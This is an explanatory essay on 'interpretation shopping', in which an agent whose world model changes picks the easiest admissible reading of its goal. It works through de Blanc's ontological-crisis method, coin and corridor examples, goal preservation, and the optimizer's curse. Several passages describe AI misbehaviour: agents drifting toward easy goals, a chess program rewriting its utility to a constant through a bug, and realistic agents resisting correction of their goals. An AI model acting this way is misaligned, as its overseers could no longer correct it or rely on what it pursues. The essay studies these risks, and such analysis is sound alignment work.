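# Interpretation shopping: when an agent chooses the most easily satisfied reading of its goal

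## Carrying a goal over to a new model of the world

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is any person or machine that acts to achieve a goal. To choose its actions, the agent needs a world model, or ontology, which consists of the states the world might be in and rules that predict which states will follow from which actions. Its goal is usually expressed as a utility function, which scores each state by how well it meets the goal. The agent uses the model to predict the outcomes of each available action, then takes the action with the highest expected score.

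An agent's utility function can score only the states in its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model, its old goal may not apply to anything in the new one, and the agent has to translate the goal. Sometimes several translations fit equally well, and an agent free to choose among them might settle on whichever it can satisfy most easily. "Interpretation shopping" is a descriptive label for that behaviour, not an established term. The established name for the underlying translation problem is "ontological crisis", which goes back to *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011).

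His first example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of holding a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics the movement of atoms determines temperature, so the designers can write the utility function in terms of atoms. If quantum mechanics then replaces classical physics in the agent's model, atoms are no longer basic, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The region's temperature has not changed, but the utility function no longer has the inputs it needs to score states.

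People seldom have trouble carrying a goal over to a new model of the world. *Rescuing the utility function*, a page on Arbital, the AI alignment website started by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of heat. When heat turned out to be disordered kinetic energy, people who liked warm water could go on liking it, because the moving particles are the heat. De Blanc wanted a systematic procedure that would do the same for an artificial agent. He considered defining the goal in terms of the agent's percepts, the raw inputs that stay the same when the model changes, but rejected this because designers care about the world outside, for which the inputs are only a proxy.

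### De Blanc's method

Suppose an agent has an old model of the world, O₀, and a new one, O₁, which it now believes is more accurate. Its utility function U is defined over the states of O₀. Both are finite state models. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a hidden state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces an observation with some probability.

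Two kinds of table describe such a model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, with one column per state giving the probability of each next state. A single output matrix A has one column per state giving the probability of each observation. De Blanc assumes that both models have the same possible actions and observations, since these belong to the agent's body, but the models may have nothing else in common.

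The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It runs in this direction because U is defined only on old states, so a new state x is scored by finding the old state it corresponds to and taking that state's utility, U(φ(x)). The map is stochastic, so it may spread one new state over several old ones with different probabilities. The new state then gets the probability-weighted average of their utilities. For example, a new state that maps with equal probability to an old state worth 0 and one worth 10 scores 5.

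How the goal carries over now depends on φ. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. It should match the models exactly if they differ only in their labels, and almost exactly if they are nearly identical. He thinks it is fair to expect them to be nearly identical because both describe the same reality. This is a large assumption, and mathematicians have not settled it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still poses the question of whether two models that make the same predictions must have internal variables that translate into one another.

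To find the best φ, de Blanc introduces a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new, which need not be a true inverse. He then borrows from computer science the idea of bisimulation, which holds when each of two systems can stand in for the other. The agent can predict what an action does in the new model either by using that model directly or by translating the present state into old terms with φ, predicting with the old model, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹. With good maps, both methods give the same prediction, and the same is true when the two models swap roles. Good maps also make translated states produce the right observations.

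Agreement is a matter of degree, and de Blanc measures it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a true probability distribution with an approximation to it. The divergence is zero when the two match. It grows as the approximation gives less probability to things that really happen: if an event is certain and the approximation gives it 90 per cent, the penalty is about 0.1 (in natural logarithms), at 1 per cent it is about 4.6, and at zero it is infinite. Writing D for the sum of these penalties over all the columns of a matrix, the agent should choose φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

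Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The first two terms test how well the old model imitates the new one, in movements and then in observations. The last two test the reverse. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra factor in each observation term that the sizes of the matrices rule out; his prose gives the version above.)

### The corridor with a fifth place

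De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the old utilities are 0, 0, 0, 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

The agent should surely stand at the right end of the corridor, though de Blanc allows that, at a stretch, the answer might be one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected. The best map his program found is shown below.

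| New place | What the agent sees | Corresponding old place | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left end | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | neither end | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | neither end | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | neither end | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | right end | 4 | 1 |

The answer agrees with intuition because the observations determine how the ends are matched. A map that matched new place 4 with the old right end would predict that the agent sees the right end there. The agent actually sees neither end there, so the penalty for that map is infinite.

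The map between the two models is less exact in the middle of the corridor. By De Blanc's own matrices, going from the new model to the old and back returns new place 3 to itself only about 28 per cent of the time, and otherwise mostly to one of its neighbours, so his remark that the round trip nearly recovers the starting point is generous. Similarly, if the agent starts in new place 2 and steps right, the new model puts it in place 3 with certainty, while the detour through the old model gives 72 per cent to place 4 and 28 per cent to place 3. These mismatches arise because the old model's four places cannot represent all five new places separately. They don't affect the goal, because it happens to be at an end of the corridor. If the designers had wanted the agent in the third of the four places, the same map would have given the five new places utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, with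 about half credit for standing in the middle of the corridor.

The quantity that the agent minimises does not include the utility function. If the goal had been the left end, φ would have been the same and the utilities would have been 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The agent works out how the models correspond before it works out what the correspondence means for its goal, so it cannot prefer a map because that map makes its goal easier to satisfy. De Blanc does not comment on this feature, but it matters a good deal for interpretation shopping.

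De Blanc searched for φ by hill-climbing, which starts from a random map and makes small improvements until none is left to make. This can end in a local optimum, a map that beats its near neighbours but is not the best overall. His program found several local optima, and he kept the best result of ten runs. He does not report what the other maps looked like or whether the agent would have gone somewhere else under them. He called the method "ad-hoc", noted that it covers only one class of models and becomes impractical for large ones, and said he hoped only to open the subject.

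### Doubts about the method

Readers on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early writing on AI risk, agreed that the problem was real but were less convinced by the solution. One objection was that a specific algorithm seemed premature, because deciding how to replace one ontology with another raises so many unsolved philosophical questions. Another was that de Blanc never explains why he chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is asymmetric. He does not say why he chose this measure over others, but the asymmetry is less of a worry than it looks, because the total treats each model as the truth once and so stays the same if the two are swapped.

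A more interesting objection concerns detail that the old model lacked. Suppose an agent wants to be as far as possible along a line of ten positions, then learns that there are really a hundred. If each block of ten new positions maps to one old position, the translated utility rises only from one block to the next. The agent gains nothing by moving from position 41 to position 49, although a steady rise seems closer to what it originally wanted. One defender pointed out that a stochastic φ could smooth out the steps, but this is not guaranteed. The critic proposed considering every utility function on the new states that averages out to the old values, and picking the one that does best on smoothness, symmetry and simplicity. Unlike de Blanc's criterion, this remedy requires preferences about what a goal should look like, but it still does not select a goal by how easy it would be to achieve.

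*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a master's thesis that credits de Blanc with first defining the problem, reproduces Stuart Armstrong's 2011 typology of what can happen when a goal fails to translate. Armstrong ranks an agent that can no longer understand the world as no danger, and one whose utility function is so scrambled that it cannot influence its own score as little danger. An agent with a scrambled function that it can still influence is very dangerous. The worst case is the old function with a lot of noise added, because people would have trouble noticing the change. Critics doubted that the cases ranked least dangerous were so safe, arguing that an agent with almost no influence over its score might gather resources on the off chance of gaining some. The typology covers only accidental damage to the goal.

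### Diamonds, and an agent that never translates

Another objection was that some agents would never have an ontological crisis. If the designers write the utility function and the agent's initial range of hypotheses in the same vocabulary, the agent cannot leave that vocabulary. Strange evidence will either confuse it or push it to explain the new phenomena in the old terms. Its utility function will still apply as before, but possibly not to anything the designers had in mind.

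*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks for a formula that would make an agent with vast computing power produce as much diamond as possible. Yudkowsky chose diamond because the goal seems easy to define precisely, as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through a design that can consider only universes made of classical atoms, which have no nuclei. When such an agent meets the evidence for nuclear and quantum physics, the simplest explanation it can consider is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating that physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation, which makes it useless to the people who wrote it even though its goal has not changed.

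The common-sense approach is for the agent to decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and carry on. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding and writes that nobody has even a candidate formula for it, although de Blanc had one for small finite models. Even with a formula, some cases would stay open. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't settle whether it counts, because the people who wrote the goal knew nothing of neutrons. Arbital compares this question to whether a chimpanzee is a person, since answering it requires a value judgement. The page advises that the agent ask its programmers, though it must first be able to find them in its new model.

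One sceptic replied that the whole difficulty comes from writing goals by hand, and that whatever process taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. That may well work for programmers, but with carbon-14 the learning process would still have to choose one interpretation.

### Whether anyone considered a convenient translation

The same questions arise for people. *Ontological crisis in humans* (Wei Dai, 2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around a house until a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics. The robot crashes because its utility function is defined over coins and furniture, and the new model contains only particles. Dai argues that human world models also treat the self, other people and inanimate matter as basic, and that people avoid the crash by keeping the old model and consulting physics when it helps, without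 ever really upgrading. Dai doubts that this can last in a future where minds can be copied or merged.

Dai also rejects the standard human example, a believer's loss of faith, which appears in LessWrong's wiki entry *Ontological crisis*. In Dai's view, a world of people and matter without gods is not very different from the same world with them. Dai considers it a harder problem if no acceptable translation exists, which is possible because people want one that is not arbitrary and evolution may have left them too much of a jumble to support it. A commenter thought instead that the problem looked "severely" underdetermined, with too many translations still possible.

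That remark comes close to describing interpretation shopping, but none of these texts considers an agent that chooses a translation because it is convenient. Pärnpuu discusses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which an agent satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that defeats its designers' intentions, for example by paralysing people's faces into smiles. But Pärnpuu treats that as a separate problem, a fault in the goal as first written.

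The research agenda on Arbital comes closest to addressing this problem. One item on its list is a proof that the agent would have no motive to shape the world so that its utility is identified one way rather than another. A related item would have the agent treat the boundaries of the things it values as historical facts that its future decisions can't change. Yudkowsky evidently saw that an agent might have a stake in how its goal is identified, but he guards against an agent that changes the world to get the answer it wants. An agent whose evidence already allows several answers would not need to do that.

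## What it means to choose a reading because it is easy

Suppose an agent has moved to a new model of the world and must still act, but its old goal now has several readings, none of which fits better than the others. Let E(a, φ) be the utility it expects from action a if reading φ is its goal. The ease of φ is the highest value of E(a, φ) among the available actions, which is how well the agent could expect to do if φ were its goal.

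One way to cope is to give each admissible reading a weight w(φ), with the weights adding up to 1, and then, summing over the readings,

choose a to maximise Σ w(φ) E(a, φ).

The weights might express how likely it is that the agent's principal, the person or body who set the goal, meant each reading. They are fixed in the sense that ease has no effect on them, although the agent may revise them if it learns more about what its principal meant. A shopper treats the reading as one more thing to choose. Its rule is to

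choose a and φ together to maximise E(a, φ).

In its pure form, interpretation shopping means selecting an admissible reading because it is easy to satisfy. An agent that ends up with the easiest reading by luck, or because that reading fits best, is not shopping. To check, one could change how easy the readings are without changing how well they fit, for instance by taking away one of the agent's actions. If the agent then changes its reading, ease was affecting the choice. De Blanc's method passes this test because it doesn't use the utility function to find a map. Milder forms of shopping include using ease only to break ties, or accepting a slightly worse fit in return for a much easier goal.

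An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so a shopper's expected score is always at least as high as that of an agent with fixed weights. Adding another admissible reading can raise the shopper's score but never lower it, so a vague goal looks at least as good to a shopper as a precise one. These comparisons only make sense if the scores are on a common scale. In de Blanc's setting they are, because every reading uses the original utility function to score the new states.

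### A coin under a lid

The simplest tie involves only two states. An agent believes there is a coin under a lid, lying heads up or tails up. It can "wait", which leaves the coin alone, or "flip", which turns the coin over without lifting the lid. Either way, it sees only the lid. Its goal is for the coin to be heads up.

The agent then adopts a model in which the object is a small magnet with either its north or its south pole facing up. Waiting and flipping work as before, but the new model has no heads or tails, so north could correspond to either. If the magnet is north up and the agent flips it, the new model predicts south up. The agent gets the same prediction by translating north into the old model, flipping the coin there, and translating the result back, whether north maps to heads or to tails. Both mappings also give the right answer for waiting and for the view of the lid, so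 de Blanc's measure of misfit is exactly zero for each. His requirement that structurally identical models should match exactly doesn't help choose between them, because both mappings meet it.

Now suppose the agent is sure that north is up, and that its utility is the share of the next ten steps, including the current one, on which the coin is heads up. If north is heads, the coin is already heads up and the agent can score 1.0 by waiting. If south is heads, it can score at most 0.9, by flipping the coin at once. A shopper decides that north is heads and waits.

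An agent that gives the two mappings equal fixed weights will also wait if flipping takes any effort, because each position of the magnet has an even chance of being heads and so every plan scores 0.5. The two agents differ in how much they value finding out which pole is on the heads side. Knowing would raise the fixed-weight agent's expected score from 0.5 to 0.95, the average of 1.0 and 0.9, assuming that its weights express uncertainty about a fact and not a permanent compromise between two goals. The shopper already expects 1.0, and looking under the lid might rule out the reading that gives it that score.

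The agent's earlier beliefs about its current state could break the tie, but de Blanc's measure of fit leaves them out. Suppose that before the lid went on, someone told the agent the coin was probably heads up, which made it 90 per cent sure of heads. Suppose also that the new model gives north a probability of 90 per cent. Mapping north to heads leaves the agent's belief unchanged, while mapping north to tails implies that the agent was badly wrong about the coin. This favours the first mapping, but not conclusively, because a better model can give an agent good reason to change its mind about where things are.

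The same comparison would have counted against the shopper's choice if the agent had been 90 per cent sure of tails. If the new model gave north and south equal chances, the two mappings would be equally easy and the agent would gain nothing by shopping. So a shopper can exploit this tie only if its new belief favours one direction and its old belief was even, ignored or lost.

A looser kind of tie can arise when designers write the goal as a description for the agent to match against whatever model it learns. Hibbard (2012) proposed this in *Model-based Utility Functions* for agents that must learn their own models of the world. In one of his examples, the agent scores 1 whenever one of its action settings equals "the environment variable that is not observed". The description works because exactly one of the three environment variables in the learned model is hidden. Hibbard acknowledges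 that in other models it might match no variable or several, and he relies on designers knowing enough about the environment to avoid this.

Suppose the learned model had two hidden variables, one that followed a regular cycle and one that behaved like fair coin tosses. A shopper would decide that the regular one was its goal, because it could match that variable almost every time and the random one only half the time. Hibbard also expects that many agents will keep learning and that their goals may then come to refer to different parts of the model, so an agent might face this choice many times.

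### Three actions and two readings

Both agents wait in the coin example, so we need a second example to show how shopping changes what an agent does. An agent has two admissible readings of its goal and three possible actions. Action A is certain to satisfy reading 1 and never satisfies reading 2. Action B satisfies reading 2 with probability 0.6 and never satisfies reading 1. Action C satisfies each reading with probability 0.55.

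| Action | Score under reading 1 | Score under reading 2 | Score with equal fixed weights | Score for a shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With equal weights, the agent chooses C, which does reasonably well whichever reading is right. The shopper chooses A and adopts reading 1. By the equal-weights standard, the shopper's mistake is small, 0.50 instead of 0.55, but it could easily be larger with different numbers.

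An agent with good reason to favour reading 1 would make the same choice as the shopper, since any fixed weight above 0.55 on that reading makes A the best action. An observer who sees the agent take A therefore can't tell whether it is shopping.

Suppose A becomes unavailable. An agent committed to reading 1 will now take C, because B is worthless under that reading. The agent with equal weights was going to take C anyway. The shopper takes B, which scores 0.60 under reading 2. It has learned nothing new about what its goal means, but it abandons reading 1 because the action that made that reading easy is gone.

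The two agents differ even more when one reading is trivial. Suppose every action satisfies reading 3. The shopper can then score 1.00 whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. For the agent with fixed weights, reading 3 adds the same amount to every action's score and so can't change the order of the actions. If each reading has a weight of one third, A scores 0.67, B 0.53 and C 0.70, and the agent still chooses C. It doesn't need to recognise or discard the trivial reading, as long as it gives some weight to the others.

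### The argument for drift

The case for expecting agents to drift toward easy goals rests on three premises:

1. When an agent adopts a new model, there is sometimes more than one admissible reading of its goal.
2. Admissible readings usually differ in ease.
3. The agent selects a reading in the way it selects an action, by expected utility, and it judges each reading by the utilities that the reading itself assigns.

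If all three are true, the agent will take the easiest admissible reading, as the shopper does above. For its goal to drift, the agent must also change models repeatedly, translating its current goal each time. Small shifts could then add up to a goal that would not have been an admissible reading of the original. This can happen only if some of the readings fit imperfectly, because a series of exact matches is itself an exact match.

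Drift of this kind may be hard to reverse. If a goal gives every state the same utility, any translation of it does too, because the average of equal numbers is the same number. An agent that reached such a goal would never recover a more demanding one by translation alone. Reaching it in one step would be difficult under de Blanc's criterion, though, because mapping every new state to a single desirable old state would fit terribly and make the old model useless for predicting the new one.

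The evidence for premise 1 comes mostly from constructed cases like the coin, since de Blanc doesn't report any rival map for his corridor that fitted as well as the best one. Premise 2 seems safe, since it would usually be a coincidence if two readings were equally easy.

Premise 3 is much more doubtful. Expected utility theory describes how an agent should choose actions once it has a utility function, and doesn't require it to choose the utility function the same way. De Blanc writes that the agent must resolve its ontological crisis before it can make plans. If so, during the crisis the agent has no goal that could give it a reason to prefer the higher-scoring reading. It can still score the readings and pick the highest, but only if its designers, knowingly or not, have given it a rule for doing so.

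### Would the agent protect its goal?

A well-known argument suggests that a capable agent would not want such a rule. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) says he expects any sufficiently advanced AI system to tend to preserve its utility function unless its designers counteract that tendency. He said in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) that "the best way to maximize your utility is to maximize your utility". An agent that loves books has a strong reason not to become one that burns them, because its future self would then work against what it wants now.

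Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a similar argument under the name "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Both writers list exceptions. An agent might change its goal to save storage space, to make a threat or promise credible, or because the goal is partly about which goals it has. In each case, the change serves the agent's present goal. Neither list includes changing a goal because another would be easier to achieve.

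Bostrom mentions the translation problem in a footnote that cites de Blanc. He writes that an agent that changes its ontology might change its goal representation to carry the old one over to the new ontology. This treats translation as a change in how the agent represents its goal, not in the goal itself, which is fair if there is one correct translation. If there are several, choosing one may change what the agent pursues.

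Hibbard gives a proof that an agent will keep its utility function. At each step, his agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow from then on. It values a policy by adding u(h), the utility of its history so far, to the discounted value of continuing with that policy. If the agent could gain by switching policies, the new policy would have to do better than the old one after some observation. This is impossible because the old policy already picks the best option after every observation, including any worthwhile switch. Hibbard assumes a constant discount rate, an environment that can't read or alter the agent's program, and an agent that switches only for a strict improvement. The proof also depends on using the same u to value both policies, which is why u(h) cancels when he compares them.

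In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compared agents that differ in which utility function they use to judge the future. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the utility function it will have at that point. They proved that its best plan is to adopt a function that gives everything the maximum score of 1. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with the constant 1, so it no longer needs to win. A "realistic" agent considers how the change would affect its later behaviour and judges the result by its current function. It leaves the bug alone because it would win fewer games if it gave every move a score of 1.

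Everitt and colleagues also strengthened Hibbard's result. Hibbard had shown that some optimal policy never modifies itself, given a rule that breaks ties in favour of no change. They showed that every policy optimal by the realistic standard makes only harmless changes to itself along the path it actually follows, however it breaks ties.

An interpretation shopper is a hedonistic agent that can adopt only admissible readings of its goal, not just any utility function. It judges each reading by the scores it would get after adopting it. Making the agent realistic would mean having it judge readings by its present goal, but that goal doesn't apply to the new states. Until the agent has a translation, it can't use the goal to compare keeping a reading with replacing it with an easier one.

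The protection can therefore lapse, because Hibbard's proof doesn't cover this situation: u(h) must have a definite value before it can cancel. His utility functions are formally defined over histories of actions and observations, which survive a change of model, but the agents he recommends use their model to calculate a history's utility. If a description in the goal matches several things in the new model, that utility has several possible values. Hibbard also says that an agent can't judge a better predictive model by looking forward with its existing one, and must learn it by looking back at its experience. He therefore treats a change of model as part of learning, outside the choices his proof covers.

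The lapse is avoidable, however. De Blanc suggests that designers define the utility function on one model and have it translated automatically to all the others before they turn the agent on. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start. An agent that foresaw a change of model might also prepare for it. Omohundro expects AI systems to make their goals explicit because they know that their future versions will want to modify themselves. Before the change, the old goal still applies, so the agent has a reason to choose a translation rule that serves that goal well and not merely one that is easy to satisfy. In the coin example, the agent could arrange for someone to record which pole is on the heads side. But it can't prepare for distinctions that its old model can't express.

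Fixed weights also restore the agent's reason to protect its goal. Suppose the agent in the second example gives readings 1 and 2 equal weight and considers adopting reading 1 alone. It can predict that it would then take action A, which is worth 0.50 by its present weights, while action C is worth 0.55, so it declines. The weighted average is itself a utility function, and a realistic agent will protect it. The standard argument has a gap only while the agent has neither a translation nor a set of weights.

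This protection has drawbacks. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal, and that an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns will have an incentive to stop learning. An agent that treated its weights as its final goal could likewise resist correction, keeping those weights even if its principal explained the goal's intended meaning.

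*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) presents a more general challenge to the idea that agents must protect their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned one. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, which concerns how well an agent pursues its ends, from ends-rationality, which concerns its reasons for having them, and argues that the usual case for goal preservation can appeal only to means-rationality. This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents. Such an agent decides whether to change its goal while the old goal is still in force, and it will decline because its designers built it to choose that way, whether or not rationality requires it. But the challenge does seem stronger during an ontological crisis, when the old goal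 doesn't determine which option is better. Whether shopping would then be irrational is a separate question from whether an agent would do it.

### When any interpretation is allowed

If there were no limit on which readings were admissible, an agent could find a reading of its goal that fit anything it did. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about rules in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he remarked that any course of action can be made to accord with a rule on some interpretation. In one of his examples, a pupil who has learned to add two passes 1,000 and writes 1,004 and then 1,008. The pupil thinks he is continuing in the same way, and one can always devise a rule under which he is.

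Everitt and colleagues give what amounts to a formal version of this for agents that can't modify themselves. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives the maximum score whenever the agent's latest action is the one the policy prescribes, so the policy is optimal for that function. If every utility function were an admissible reading of the goal, an interpretation shopper could do anything and still count as having achieved it.

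The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that nothing in our use of words settles which things they refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) sets out his permutation argument using the sentence "A cat is on a mat". Putnam defined two properties, cat* and mat*. In the actual world cherries are cats* and trees are mats*, but he defined the properties so that "A cat* is on a mat*" is true in exactly the possible worlds where "A cat is on a mat" is true. One could therefore take "cat" to mean cat* and "mat" to mean mat* without changing whether the sentence is true in any possible world. Every predicate in a language can be reinterpreted in a similar way.

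This kind of reinterpretation would not help an agent looking for an easier reading of its goal. If the goal is that a cat be on a mat, the reinterpreted goal is satisfied in exactly the same circumstances as the original, so it is no easier to achieve. In the coin example, however, swapping heads and tails changes which outcome counts as success.

Putnam's companion argument would help a shopper much more. It is about an ideal theory of the world, one that passes every test we could set. If the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, then some assignment of things to words makes the theory true. Putnam concluded that an ideal theory could not be false. By the same reasoning, an agent whose goal is a consistent description could find some interpretation on which the world already matches it. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, repeats a joke that shows the flaw in this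 reasoning. A theorist tells a critic who offers a counterexample that he has misunderstood the theorist's words, "For I intended that there be no counterexamples."

One reply to Putnam is that words must stand in the right relation to what they refer to. On a causal account, "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, have caused people to use the word as they do. Putnam answered that this only adds more theory, since the word "cause" can be reinterpreted like any other. Lewis and the philosopher Michael Devitt replied that Putnam had confused the causal constraint with the sentence describing it. An interpretation can make that sentence true without meeting the constraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers appear to side with Lewis, although it is an open question whether newer versions of Putnam's argument escape the objection.

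The distinction also matters in designing agents. If designers add an instruction to use the intended reading, an agent that shops for interpretations can choose an easy reading of "intended" too. But if the part of the agent that decides which readings are admissible actually depends on the causal history of the goal, the agent has no further text to interpret. A record of which pole was on the heads side works this way if the agent is designed to use it.

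Lewis's own solution was that some properties are better candidates for reference than others because they are more natural, meaning they mark real divisions in the world. Being a cat is more natural than being a cat*. A page from the University of Manchester (2017) on one of his letters describes such properties as "reference magnets". On this view, the best interpretation balances making what we say true against giving our words natural things to refer to. The drawback is that one has to believe that the world itself sorts classes of things into natural and arbitrary ones, as van Fraassen observes in *Putnam's Paradox*, a later paper with the same short title.

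Requiring a reading to be natural would exclude contrived readings like the one that rewards whatever the agent does. It wouldn't help with the coin, because "north up" is just as natural as "south up". The most natural reading may also be undemanding.

Wittgenstein instead argued that if any action can be made to accord with a rule, then any action can also be made to conflict with it, and "accord" and "conflict" lose their meaning. He concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what they call following or breaking the rule in actual cases. This answer suits human communities with established practices. An agent in an ontological crisis could draw on how people had applied its goal in the past, but it would still have to decide how those cases apply to its new model.

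### How far preserved predictions narrow the choice

An agent does not have to accept every interpretation. De Blanc's requirement that a map preserve predictions excludes nearly all the interpretations that Putnam's and Wittgenstein's arguments would allow. When the two models have the same structure, any two perfect maps differ only by a symmetry, a rearrangement of the states that leaves every prediction unchanged.

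The only such rearrangement of de Blanc's four-place corridor leaves everything where it is. Even if the agent couldn't see the ends, they would differ because a different move leaves it standing still at each one. If only the names of the places changed, the agent would have one perfect map and nothing to choose. The coin has a second such rearrangement, which swaps its two sides.

But the number of symmetries grows quickly with the number of coins. Suppose there are ten coins, each with its own lid and flip action, and the agent's goal is for all of them to be heads up. There are 1,024 possible arrangements. If predictions don't have to be preserved, the number of ways to map the old arrangements one to one onto the new ones has more than 2,600 digits. Preserving predictions cuts this to 1,024, because each coin can independently be mapped in either of two ways. If the agent is sure which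 poles are facing up, exactly one of these maps implies that all ten coins are already heads up, and a shopper would choose it.

Each reliable record of which pole is on a coin's heads side halves the number of maps, so ten such records, one for each coin, would leave only one map and no easier reading to choose. Detailed models of the real world are also likely to have few exact symmetries, since most things differ in some way that eventually affects what an agent observes. Near ties are probably a more common problem, and their outcome depends on how much worse a reading can fit and still be allowed. De Blanc avoids that question by always taking the map that fits best. With ten coins, though, 1,024 maps would fit equally well, and his program's choice among them would depend on where its random search started.

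## Why the best-scoring reading disappoints

In the coin example, the agent knew exactly how well each reading fitted and how high it could score. An agent with a large and partly mistaken model of the world would have to estimate both. If it always chooses the reading with the best estimates, it will tend to choose one it has overestimated. Decision analysts have studied this effect for choices in general, and much of what they found applies to choosing a reading.

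### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors would average out to zero if the analysis were repeated many times. The chosen option is still worth less, on average, than its estimate.

In the simplest case, every option is truly worth zero and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates is then the largest of three random errors, which averages 0.85. That average rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 2.51 with a hundred, although the chosen option is still worth zero.

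Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that the average disappointment is never negative. Let W be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. W is worth no more than B, so W's estimate exceeds W's true value by at least as much as it exceeds B's true value. W's estimate is also at least as high as B's, so it exceeds B's true value by at least as much as B's own estimate does. The error in B's estimate averages zero, because the true values alone determine which option is B.

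The curse is weaker when the options really differ. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the person picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. (The original paper put it at 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure after learning of an error in their simulation.)

Shared errors also do less harm. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The winner's estimate is too high three times in four if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they always match, in which case there is no bias. So if an agent overrates its own abilities, every reading may look easier by about the same amount, which would make its forecasts too optimistic without affecting its choice of reading.

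### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what one expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of the options vary around a mean m with variance τ², and the errors have variance σ². If both are normally distributed, the best guess at the true value of an option whose raw estimate is V is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

If the errors vary as much as the true values do, the multiplier is one half, so an option with an estimate of 2 in a field that averages 0 is probably worth about 1. If the true values hardly differ, the multiplier is close to zero and the estimates should get little weight. Given all the estimates, the corrected values are right on average, even for the option that ranks highest, so choosing that option doesn't lead to systematic disappointment.

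When all the estimates are equally reliable and the options share the same prior, shrinkage lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine may be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest of them reads 60. Anyone who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60, but each of those nine boxes holds only 45 coins.

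Other readers of the post reasonably asked where the prior expectations would come from. Yudkowsky adds in *Goodhart's Curse* that the remedy works only if both the prior and the estimates of error are right, and that a wide enough search will find the options for which they are wrong. Some remedies depend less on a prior. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) construct estimates and confidence intervals for a winning option that take into account that it was selected. Ben-Haim suggests setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the option that would still meet it with the largest error in its estimate. Someone who needed at least 48 coins would then take the box with the exact label. But this method still requires some idea of how large the errors might be.

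### Errors about fit and errors about ease

An agent can overestimate how easy a reading is to satisfy or how well it fits the original goal. If it overestimates the ease, it will probably notice, because it will achieve its new goal less well than it expected. If it overestimates the fit, it adopts a goal that is further from the old one than it thought, and it may achieve that goal perfectly without ever discovering the mistake.

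Suppose three readings each have a true fit of 6 and a true ease of 5 on ten-point scales. The agent estimates both values for each reading, and every estimate is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability and independently of the others. The agent adds the two estimates for each reading and chooses the reading with the highest total. For any one reading, the total is 2 points too high with probability 1/4, correct with probability 1/2 and 2 points too low with probability 1/4. For the chosen reading, those probabilities become 37/64, 26/64 and 1/64, so its total is too high by 1.125 points on average.

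Errors in ease and errors in fit each contribute half of this overestimate, because they behave identically. The winner's estimated fit therefore averages about 6.56, while its true fit is 6. Fit would be overestimated even more without the errors in ease. If the agent knew that all three readings had an ease of exactly 5, errors in fit alone would decide the winner, and its fit would be overestimated by 0.75 on average.

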